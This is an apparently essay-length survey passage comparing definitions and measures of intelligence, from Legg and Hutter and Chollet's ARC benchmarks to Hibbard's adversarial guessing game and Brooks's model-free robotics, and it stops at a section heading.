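The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. It could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, but it seems to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to their measure.

Leike and Hutter prove something close to this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. An agent could follow a table of what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet in its first k steps, then repeat any fixed action. For a large enough k, this agent scores almost as high as AIXI. If each reward counts for 95% as much as the one before, everything after step 100 carries only about 0.6% of the total weight, so a table covering 100 steps would come within 0.006 of AIXI's score. That table would be impossible to build,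 because with just ten possible observations per step it would need about 10⁹⁹ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how the machine works. A table that succeeds in a huge range of environments has an amazing ability, however wasteful it is. They argue similarly that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined situation, the measure already includes that situation. If it affects performance in none, it makes no practical difference and is hard even to define.

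This is consistent, but one can share Block's intuition without denying that understanding has effects, since something has to fill in the table. *disentangling competence and intelligence* treats a lookup table as the lowest level of cognition, and notes that an agent can create one by working out its actions with a model and storing the answers. The table's success would then be good evidence of intelligence in whatever produced the entries. Similarly, people usually credit the excellent moves in a chess book to the skill of whoever worked them out, not to the book.

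The table may also have a world model. The proof by Richens and colleagues concerns what an agent does, so it should apply to any table that meets its conditions. Such a table would have an implicit world model, although nobody would find it by reading a few entries.

### Competence and intelligence

According to *disentangling competence and intelligence*, Legg and Hutter actually define competence. An agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals in most environments, but it would be odd to call it less intelligent. The post makes a similar point about companies, which can do many things that no individual can. They also act on the world in very different ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to intelligence.

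The objection works against the informal definition, but the formula can be defended against it. In the formula, the agent only receives and sends signals, so its legs belong to the environment. Losing them puts the same policy in a different environment, and the score doesn't change because it already covers every environment. McCarthy's later definition, which Legg and Hutter include in their collection, excludes legs more directly by limiting intelligence to "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

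In real tests, it is hard to separate an agent's intelligence from its physical abilities. If we compare a robot with a child by asking each to tidy a kitchen, we are also comparing their hands. With a company, it is hard even to say where the agent ends, since its employees do both the thinking and the physical work.

The formula also leaves out speed, which many people would count as part of intelligence. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second. This would suit the post's aim of studying processing speed separately from intelligence.

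A different problem is that scores depend on motivation as well as intelligence. A child bored by puzzles may do badly on a puzzle test she could easily have passed. Likewise, an agent that doesn't care about the reward will score poorly however good it is at getting what it does want.

### Optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed a measure that starts from the agent's own preferences. To find an agent's optimisation power, list the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent would like them, and see what share are at least as good as the one it got:

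Optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

For example, ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders. If someone wants them in alphabetical order and arranges them that way, they have achieved about 21.8 bits of optimisation, because only one of those orders is what they wanted. If a hundred orders were at least as good as the result, the figure would be about 15.1 bits. Someone who wanted one particular arrangement by colour and achieved it would also score 21.8 bits. Each score depends on the person's own preferences rather than on a reward chosen by a tester.

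It is difficult to know what the agent wants. An observer who assumes that a boulder wanted to end up exactly where it stopped rolling will give it a very high score. The score also depends on how the observer counts outcomes, much as Legg and Hutter's depends on the reference machine. If the observer also counts the ways each book could stand upside down, someone who wants every book upright gets ten extra bits, even if they were all upright to begin with.

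Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power. He described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, so an agent is less intelligent if it needs more time or other resources for the same results. Block's table would do very badly by this standard because it is so large.

### A definition in terms of cognitive processes

Ngo objected to defining a world model by its predictions, and he has a similar complaint about defining intelligence by success. He thinks a behavioural definition was a good place to start when researchers were wary of discussing highly general AI at all. He would now prefer a definition based on cognitive processes such as planning and abstraction. He thinks this would give more insight into highly general AI, even if both definitions ranked every possible agent in the same order.

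Legg and Hutter would answer that such definitions often replace one undefined term with another. The psychologist Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, but abstract thinking then needs a definition too. That is a reason to define the processes carefully rather than leave them out. Past scores alone are a poor guide to untested cases, as with the tide table and Kelvin's machine.

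A cognitive definition also leaves open whether greater intelligence could be a disadvantage overall. Legg and Hutter's definition rules this out, because it defines greater intelligence as doing better overall. Suppose a buyer reads the program of every automated seller and deals only with those too simple to cheat her. A seller that can plan further ahead loses the sale because of that ability. It seems natural to call that seller more intelligent and worse off. Legg and Hutter's formula can't represent this case, because its environments respond only to what an agent does.

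## The view that intelligence is efficient learning, or a profile of abilities

Block's table has an answer for every situation, but many people would credit whoever filled it in. In a similar thought, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He treats skill as a product of intelligence, so by his definition a system can be very skilled but hardly intelligent.

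### Why skill is not enough

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn it can probably learn many other things. Chollet argues that we can't reason this way about machines, because their builders can give them skill by other means. After Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers found that neither the program nor what they had learned from building it was much use outside similar board games.

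Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill. The builder can put the knowledge in by hand, as when an engineer works out the answer to an IQ test question and writes a program that produces it. That program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof. The builder can also supply a huge amount of training data. For example, a program could store millions of game situations, each with a good action, and handle a new situation by copying the action from the most similar one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would only cope with small variations on what it had stored, however much data it had.

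### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet separates intelligence from skill by asking how much help the system had. He takes the shortest program that does the task well enough, here called the solution, and measures how much of it came from each source of help. H(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y.

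Priors: P = [H(solution) − H(solution | system at the start)] ÷ H(solution)

Generalisation difficulty: GD = H(solution | system at the start, training program) ÷ H(solution)

The training program is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples. P is the share of the solution that the system has before it starts, and GD is the share missing from both the training program and the initial system. Experience, E, is the share that training supplies. Chollet counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so repeated lessons don't raise a fast learner's E.

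Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and one of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero". If the correct label for −0.1 turns out to be true, that rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. Chollet concludes that the simplest program for past cases may throw away information that future cases need.

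The formula then becomes, in outline:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × GD ÷ (P + E)]

Chollet also averages GD ÷ (P + E) over the possible courses of training, and a course that doesn't bring the system up to the required skill adds nothing. For example, suppose three systems end up equally good at the same card game, with these invented figures:

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | GD ÷ (P + E) |
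|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Ready-made player | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More practice lowers the slow learner's score in two ways, since it increases the experience in the denominator and leaves less to generalise. The ready-made player scores zero because all its skill came from its builder.

Whoever does the measuring decides the value of each task. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all agents, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few cities, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest city next. He therefore recommends measuring machines on the tasks that people can learn.

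The formula has no separate term for world models. They are a means to skill, and their effect on the score depends on where they came from. A system that builds a good model from a few observations needs less experience, so its score goes up. If a developer installs the same model beforehand, the system has higher priors and its score goes down, even if it acts the same way. So on Chollet's view, a more accurate model doesn't in itself make an agent more intelligent, which contradicts the claim that intelligence is the good use of good models.

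Chen objected that children would then count as more intelligent than adults. Similarly, a doctor with forty years' practice may learn less from the next hundred patients than a student would, but it seems odd to call her less intelligent for that reason. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet doesn't claim more than this. He writes that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to guide research towards flexible machines. That is a fair defence of his definition as a research target, but it leaves open whether the doctor or the student is more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

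### Too little knowledge and too little time

Chollet's formula counts information but not computing time or energy, though he suggests that other versions could include them. In the 1990s, the AI researcher Pei Wang made limited resources part of his definition of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter included in their collection: the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

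Wang means by this that the system has finite processing power, that tasks can arrive at any moment and have deadlines, and that nothing limits what evidence or tasks may turn up. A taxi driver in an unfamiliar city works under all these conditions. She can't consider every street, her passenger is in a hurry, and the next passenger may ask for a place she has never heard of.

The definition rules out AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. It also rules out Block's table and any program that solves a fixed problem, such as sorting a list, by a fixed method, however well it works. On a strict reading, it excludes a trained network that has stopped learning, unless what it picks up during a conversation counts as adapting.

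Wang, like Chollet, treats a world model as a means. Adapting involves using past experience to prepare for the future, so the system has to predict. But Wang judges a system's beliefs by the evidence in its experience, not by how closely they match the world. By that standard, nothing was wrong with agent B's model in the parcel example, because its figure for route 1 fitted the few trips it had seen.

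Wang's condition concerns what a system can cope with in general, so having enough knowledge for one situation doesn't disqualify an agent. A grandmaster who reaches an endgame she has memorised is still intelligent, because she can also cope with positions she has never seen. A more serious problem is that the definition provides no scale. It separates systems that adapt under these conditions from systems that don't, but it doesn't rank those that do.

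### Games without instructions

Chollet grants that nobody could measure all of a system's prior knowledge, so he recommends comparing systems whose priors are similar. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus as a test for such comparisons. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The only prior knowledge the puzzles rely on is what he takes to be innate in people, for example that objects persist and that some objects pursue goals.

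Machines eventually did well on these puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original test and 90.4% on its harder successor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suggests that some models had in effect practised for the test. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the testers had not given it that numbering. In Chollet's terms, such a model has larger priors than the test assumes.

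In March 2026 the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The Foundation wants the games to test exploring, building a world model, setting goals and planning. However, the score depends only on how many levels the player completes and how many moves they take, not on what is inside the player.

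For each completed level, the tester divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. The squaring is meant to discourage trying everything. A level's score can reach 115%, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an agent matches the human on the first two levels, takes twice as many moves on level 3 and fails level 4, it gets (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 25%.

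The human number is roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that any given game can be solved by at least some people, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, under earlier rules that compared the AI with the second-best of the ten players.) If every game had five levels, an agent could score 0.50% over the 55 games in this part of the test by completing only the first level of about four of them, as efficiently as a person. By July the record had reached 7.8%, and Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%.

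In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. The harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. EconoTimes' later report, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), gives the same figures and notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher one.

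Companies and testers have argued about which kind of score is fair. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software made for the benchmark is not, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. The Foundation had a good reason to exclude such software. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another, so much of the skill seemed to come from the people who wrote the harness. Astra's 99.9% meets Chollet's standard, but the 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies.

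With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its replays suggest that it used world models to do this. With the Standard harness, it wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it played a maze game by writing one program to model the guards' patrols and another to check the model's predictions against what it saw.

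A player can make some progress with a much poorer model. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. It predicted that something would happen, but not what, and scored 12.58% on the hidden games by exploring widely. (Those were different games, so one can't compare this figure directly with the 0.50%.)

### What the move count leaves out

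The number of moves measures how much experience the player needed within the game, but not how much it had beforehand. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need few moves, and its score would make it look like a fast learner. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on the previous Opus by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It described the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

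The Foundation tries to prevent this by keeping the scored games private and making them unlike the public ones. It also treats two games as too similar if a program that solves both can be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. These precautions make it hard to train on the scored games, but not on other games of the same kind. The Witness results are a small piece of evidence, and they concern Opus 5 rather than Astra, but they are what one would expect if part of the gain had come from priors.

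This scoring also counts only moves, not how much thinking goes into them. Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The comparison is rough because much of the $13 pays for a person's time. But on Wang's view, a player that needs that much computation to save a few moves has not clearly shown more intelligence than one that thinks less before moving.

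ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and success at them is at most evidence of efficient learning in that setting.

### A profile of abilities

Other researchers define general intelligence by listing what an intelligent person can do and checking how much of it a machine can do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), an early use of this approach for AI, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated systems by breadth and performance. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults. The three higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, reaching the 99th percentile, and outperforming everyone.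 They rated ChatGPT as Emerging among general systems and Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level among narrow ones.

Morris and colleagues chose to rate what a system can do rather than how it does it, so world models matter to these levels only as a means to performance. The main difficulty is that a percentile depends on which tasks the tester includes, and they provided no fixed list. They replied that no list could cover every task, so a good test would have to keep adding new ones. This is sensible, but it means two testers could put the same system at different levels.

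*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by finding out which test results tend to correlate in people. It scores ten domains of ability, each worth 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
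|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

World models are part of this definition, but they are spread across separate items. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the term with a test of whether events in a video are physically plausible, one of five kinds of test that share 4 points. Other items also require predictions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a closed can are mouldy. Planning, which is central to using a model, is worth 1 point, no more than skill with a computer mouse.

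Chollet's argument about chess applies here too. A good result on a memory or reasoning test may show a broad ability in a person, but a machine's builders can train it on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions and using fresh ones, and they define the abilities by tasks rather than by fixed sets of questions. This would expose a system that had memorised the answers, but might not expose one that had learned to do each kind of task without being able to learn a new kind. The tests do include some learning, however. In one, the test-taker must infer an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each choice was right.

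*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that an established theory gives the definition a firmer basis, but objects that applying it still involves many free choices, such as how to adapt the human tests to machines, which memory aids to allow, and how to weight the domains and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% while storing no long-term memories. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, this would make the total equal to the lowest domain score, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

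They therefore advise testers to report the whole profile and not just the total. The profile is enough to compare the two models, because GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and would come out ahead with any positive weights. A person with an ordinary memory who never got far in mathematics would beat GPT-5 in memory and lose to it in mathematics. The profile would show where they differ, but which of them is more intelligent would depend on the weights.

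## The view that intelligence is the capacity to defeat other agents

Having two agents compete is one way to compare them without choosing weights. Rivals also make up a large part of many agents' environments. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), Bill Hibbard points out that markets, politics and war include contests in which each side gains by predicting what the other will do. He studied a very simple contest of this kind and later used it to define a measure of intelligence.

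### A guessing game

The game has two players, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the digits match; otherwise the evader wins. Each then sees what the other chose, and they play again. Game theorists call a single round matching pennies. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) traces the repeated version to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used it to argue that people are by nature unpredictable.

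Suppose the evader follows one of four rules: always play 0, always play 1, repeat the predictor's last guess, or play the opposite of the predictor's last guess. In the first round, the last two rules treat the "last guess" as 0. The predictor doesn't know which rule the evader is using, so it keeps a list of the rules that fit everything so far and guesses with the first one on the list. If the evader is in fact playing the opposite of the last guess, the game goes like this:

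| Round | Guess | Evader's digit | Winner | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Evader | Always 1; opposite |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Predictor | Always 1; opposite |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Evader | Opposite |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Predictor | Opposite |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Predictor | Opposite |

From round 4 on, the predictor wins every time.

If the evader instead repeats the predictor's last guess, the predictor guesses 0 and sees 0 in every round. It never finds out whether the evader is copying it or always playing 0, but it still wins every round. So to win, the predictor needs to be right about what its opponent does in the game they actually play, but not about what the opponent would have done if the predictor had guessed differently.

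Using a prediction in this game is trivial. The predictor plays the digit it expects the evader to play, and an evader that can predict the guess plays the other digit. The game therefore tests how well an agent models its opponent and leaves out most of what goes into using a model well.

### A race for computing power

Hibbard proves that the predictor's method also works against a far larger set of evaders. For any limit on computing time that a program can calculate, such as n² steps for the nth digit, some predictor learns to predict every evader program that stays within the limit, meaning that it makes no mistakes against that evader after some round.

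In round n, this predictor runs every program up to n bits long, up to the step limit, and gives each one the predictor's guesses so far. It discards the programs that don't reproduce the evader's digits and uses the first one left to guess the next digit. The evader's own program eventually joins the list. After that, each program ahead of it can cause at most one more mistake, because a wrong guess eliminates the program that made it. Only finitely many programs are ahead of it, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

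By the same method, some evader learns to escape every predictor within the limit, working out what the predictor will guess and playing the other digit. The two results are compatible because a player that runs so many programs takes longer than the time limit on the opponents it can beat, so an opponent with even more time can beat it. Hibbard concludes that the game is a race for computing resources, and that a side with enough of an advantage to simulate all possible opponents can always win.

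The predictor would need enormously more computing power than its opponent. By round 400, it may have more than 10¹²⁰ programs to run. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe could have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. The proof therefore does not show whether a player with twice its opponent's computing power would have any advantage.

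Hibbard studied more modest resources by running experiments in which two programs used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour. The size of each program's table represented its computing resources. The table grew when the program won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one program eventually got all the resources and kept them.

This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the experiment rewarded each win with more resources. If two people bet a pound on each toss of a fair coin, one of them will eventually have all the money too, even though neither is better at the game. But when Hibbard had the programs choose at random more often, neither could keep all the resources, which suggests that a larger table did help in the rounds that weren't left to chance. A more direct test would keep the two tables at fixed, unequal sizes and count how often each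 program wins.

Even if the agent with more computing power wins, it may not be more intelligent. Suppose two copies of a program play each other, and one wins because it runs on a faster machine. Many people would say that the copies are equally intelligent and that one has better equipment. Hibbard later discussed a proposal to adjust scores for resources. He found it interesting, but thought it was also useful to know what an agent can do regardless of how much computing it uses. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, warn that weighting scores by the resources an agent uses would favour a "hyperactive" agent that acts at random but extremely fast. They prefer to give every agent a fixed amount of time.

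### The hardest opponents an agent can beat

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) turned the game into a measure of intelligence. Like Alexander, Hibbard objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives most weight to simple environments. He also objected that it counts rewards from the first step, whereas people usually get time to learn before anyone judges them.

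His measure sorts evaders into levels by how much computing time they need. In his example, level 50 contains the evaders that eventually take fewer than 50 steps for each digit, and level 150 contains those that eventually take fewer than 50n steps for the nth digit. At higher levels, the limit grows faster with n. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

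In a second version, Hibbard sorts evaders by their number of internal states, which limits how much they can remember. An evader with one state can react only to the last guess, so level 1 consists of exactly the four rules in the example. The predictor in the example beats all four and makes no mistakes after round 3. But if it guesses 0 whenever no rule on its list fits, it loses half the rounds to an evader that alternates between 0 and 1, which requires two states. Its score is therefore (1, 3), where 1 is the level it reaches and 3 is the last round in which it might make a mistake at that level. A higher level or an earlier last mistake means more intelligence.

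An agent must beat every evader at a level to pass it, so failing against a single evader can greatly lower its score. An agent that could predict every evader up to level 500 except one at level 3 would score 2, ranking below an agent that could predict every evader up to level 4 and none beyond. In Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, failing in one environment lowers an agent's score by no more than that environment's weight. Hibbard suggests that a tester might pass agents that predict correctly in only some proportion of rounds. This would allow for occasional mistakes, but an agent would still fail a level if it couldn't predict one of the evaders there at all.

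In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate the 2011 measure's idea that an agent is more intelligent if it can defeat opponents whose running times grow faster from its way of numbering the levels, which they consider somewhat arbitrary. We learn little about how much harder an agent's opponents are from knowing that it is one level above another agent, so Alexander and Hibbard look for better ways to measure growth. One is the notation that computer scientists already use to classify programs. For example, an agent might be able to beat every opponent whose running time grows no faster than n², or n³.

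This notation gives labels rather than numbers, and Alexander and Hibbard prove that ordinary numbers can't replace them. Suppose every running time had a number, with faster growth always getting a higher number and no limit on how high the numbers go. Choose one running time with a number above 1, another with a number above 2, and so on. Some running time grows faster than all of these, so its number would have to be larger than every whole number, which is impossible for an ordinary number.

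They suggest using number systems that include infinite numbers. In one, a time limit of n steps corresponds to ω, the first infinite ordinal, n² corresponds to ω², and nⁿ to ω^ω. An agent's score then depends on the highest limit within which it can beat every opponent.

No program can calculate these scores in general because, as with AIXI, it would have to determine which programs ever finish. For example, a predictor could guess 1 until some other program finishes, then switch to a much better strategy. Whether it ranks above a predictor that always guesses 1 depends on whether the other program finishes.

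Alexander and Hibbard suggest measuring a general AI's intelligence by ordering it to play the predictor in the guessing game. They grant that the AI might be bad at this game but very intelligent in other ways, and that one could equally order it to play chess and use its chess rating. They prefer the guessing game partly because it has no highest score. For any predictor, someone can build another that beats all the same evaders and at least one more.

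### Predicting a rival and outdoing it

The forum post *more on predicting agents* proposes a simpler way to think about relative intelligence, as one agent's ability to predict another. In its example, an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree k, and a predictor can represent only polynomials up to degree j. The predictor can in principle predict the agent perfectly if j is greater than k, but will often be wrong if j is less than k.

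Suppose the agent plays the square numbers, 1, 4, 9 and so on. A predictor that uses only straight lines predicts 7 after 1 and 4. One that uses quadratic curves can predict every later number correctly, but it needs three numbers first, because many such curves pass through 1 and 4. So a predictor with more flexible models may need more evidence, and it might learn more slowly against a very simple opponent.

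According to the post, an agent can have a decisive advantage if it can predict its rival and the rival can't predict it. One reader replies that predicting a rival doesn't always mean doing better. Suppose Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours working alone, and each knows this and can predict what the other will do. Each still thinks their own way is better, and at least one of them may be wrong. Similarly, a chess player may foresee the champion's next move and still have no good answer to it. Hibbard's game doesn't have this problem, because the right response to a prediction is obvious.

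Something can also defeat an opponent without predicting anything. Another reader gives the example of pathogens that evolve resistance to drugs. They only react to what doctors do, though they can seem to anticipate it. If defeating people were enough for intelligence, some bacteria would be more intelligent than the people they kill. A defender of the view could answer that bacteria win only one kind of contest, but would then have to specify which contests count.

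### Coins and circles

The equilibrium strategy in the guessing game is to toss a fair coin, which wins half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. A reader of the post points out that if being harder to predict made an agent more intelligent, nothing would be more intelligent than a true random number generator.

Hibbard's measure avoids this result. A predictor that tosses a coin would score 0, because it never learns to predict even an evader that always plays 0. His levels also contain only evaders that follow fixed rules, so no agent has to predict a coin. The objection does work against the view that one agent is more intelligent than another whenever the first would defeat the second, because even the most intelligent player can do no better than draw with a coin in this game.

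Without true randomness in each round, the game has no best player. Brand and Dowe consider players whose programs always finish. Any such program loses to some other program in all but a limited number of rounds. Choosing a program at random beforehand hardly helps, because the opponent can prepare for nearly all the likely choices. Brand and Dowe compare the game to a contest to name the highest number, in which every number loses to a higher one.

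Another problem is that victories can form a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, who beats one who always chooses scissors, who beats the first. Their results therefore can't be used to rank them. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) suggest measuring how serious this problem is by taking agents three at a time and checking how often their results put them in a strict order. If nearly every group of three can be ordered, a ranking is a fair summary of who beats whom.

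Schaul and colleagues suggest ranking agents by their results in games with several players, for example with Elo ratings, as in chess. They say this may describe an agent's capabilities more richly than a score from single-player games, but is "not quite as objective". Ratings can also fail to show who beats whom. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If they meet equally often, they get equal ratings, which predict an even match between any two of them, but in each pairing the same player always wins.

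### Scoring against a population

The most natural response to the circle is to score each agent against a population of opponents. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The table gives each player's average score against two populations of players who never change their choice.

| Player | 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | 20% rock, 30% paper, 50% scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −0.1 | +0.2 |
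| Always paper | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Always scissors | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Paper comes first against one population and last against the other. But a fourth player, who notices what an opponent keeps choosing and switches to whatever beats it, would score close to 1 against both in a long game. So a population score can pick out an agent that is much better at modelling its opponents, even if the order of the others depends on the population. The choice of population matters much as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter.

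Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define social intelligence as expected performance in a set of environments with other agents. They accept that the tester has to choose which environments and agents to include and how much weight to give each, and the result depends on these choices. They mention an earlier proposal to start with some population and repeatedly give more weight to the agents that do well. This would make the opponents harder to beat in games where players can be roughly ranked on a single scale of skill. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the weights could cycle forever, because scissors does better as paper gets more weight.

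Schaul and colleagues also consider games against a fixed opponent, such as Deep Blue. They treat the opponent as part of the environment, so the environment is more complex if the opponent's program is longer or uses more computing time. More complex environments get less weight, so defeating a powerful chess program would add less to an agent's score than defeating a simple one. This is almost the reverse of Hibbard's approach, in which only harder opponents can raise an agent's level. Schaul and colleagues defend their weighting by arguing that there are many more complex games than simple ones, so the complex ones still count for a lot in total.

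The view comes close to Legg and Hutter's if agents are measured against a population of opponents. Their definition counts other agents as part of the environment, so an agent that can defeat many different opponents is succeeding in many environments. The view still differs from theirs in claiming that environments with opponents matter most.

### Anticipation and cooperation

An agent can defeat another without having any model of it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents that each have to find the way out of a separate copy of the same maze. A tester could score them against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss, but neither would affect what the other did. To find out whether a contest rewards foreseeing what an opponent will do, they define an anticipation benefit:

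Anticipation benefit = ½ × (average reward against the opponent − average reward against a random player)

Rewards run from −1 to 1. In a 100-round guessing game, the predictor in the first example loses two rounds to the evader that plays the opposite of its last guess and wins the other 98, for an average reward of 0.96. Against a coin it would average 0, so its anticipation benefit is 0.48.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call this a simplified approach, and it can overstate or understate how much a player anticipates. A player who always guesses 0 gets a benefit of 0.5 against an evader that always plays 0, without anticipating anything. A good chess player beats a random opponent almost every time, so no other opponent could give her a noticeably higher reward. Her benefit therefore can't be much above zero, even though she spends most of the game working out what her opponent will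 do.

The view that intelligence is the capacity to defeat others also leaves out cooperation. A person who could outwit any rival but couldn't carry a sofa downstairs with a friend would lack part of what most people count as social intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore define a second anticipation benefit, for partners. It is a quarter of the difference between what two partners earn in total when paired with each other and what they earn in total when each has a random partner instead.

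Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if they pass safely and −1 if they don't. If both keep left, they always pass safely and together earn 2. With a partner who picks a side at random, each would pass safely half the time and average 0. The benefit is therefore 0.5. But neither driver needs to have predicted anything, since each may keep left out of habit and would do the same on an empty road.

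## The view that intelligent behaviour needs no world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought machines could do a great deal without predicting anything, just as drivers who keep left out of habit pass each other safely. In the traditional design, one part of the robot turned sensor readings into a description of the world, and another reasoned about that description to decide what to do. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks instead divided the robot into parts that run side by side, each connecting what it senses directly to action.

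Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that a robot has little use for a copy of the world because it can look at the world itself whenever it needs to. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough. A stored map of an office, by contrast, is out of date as soon as someone moves a chair.

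### Robots built in layers

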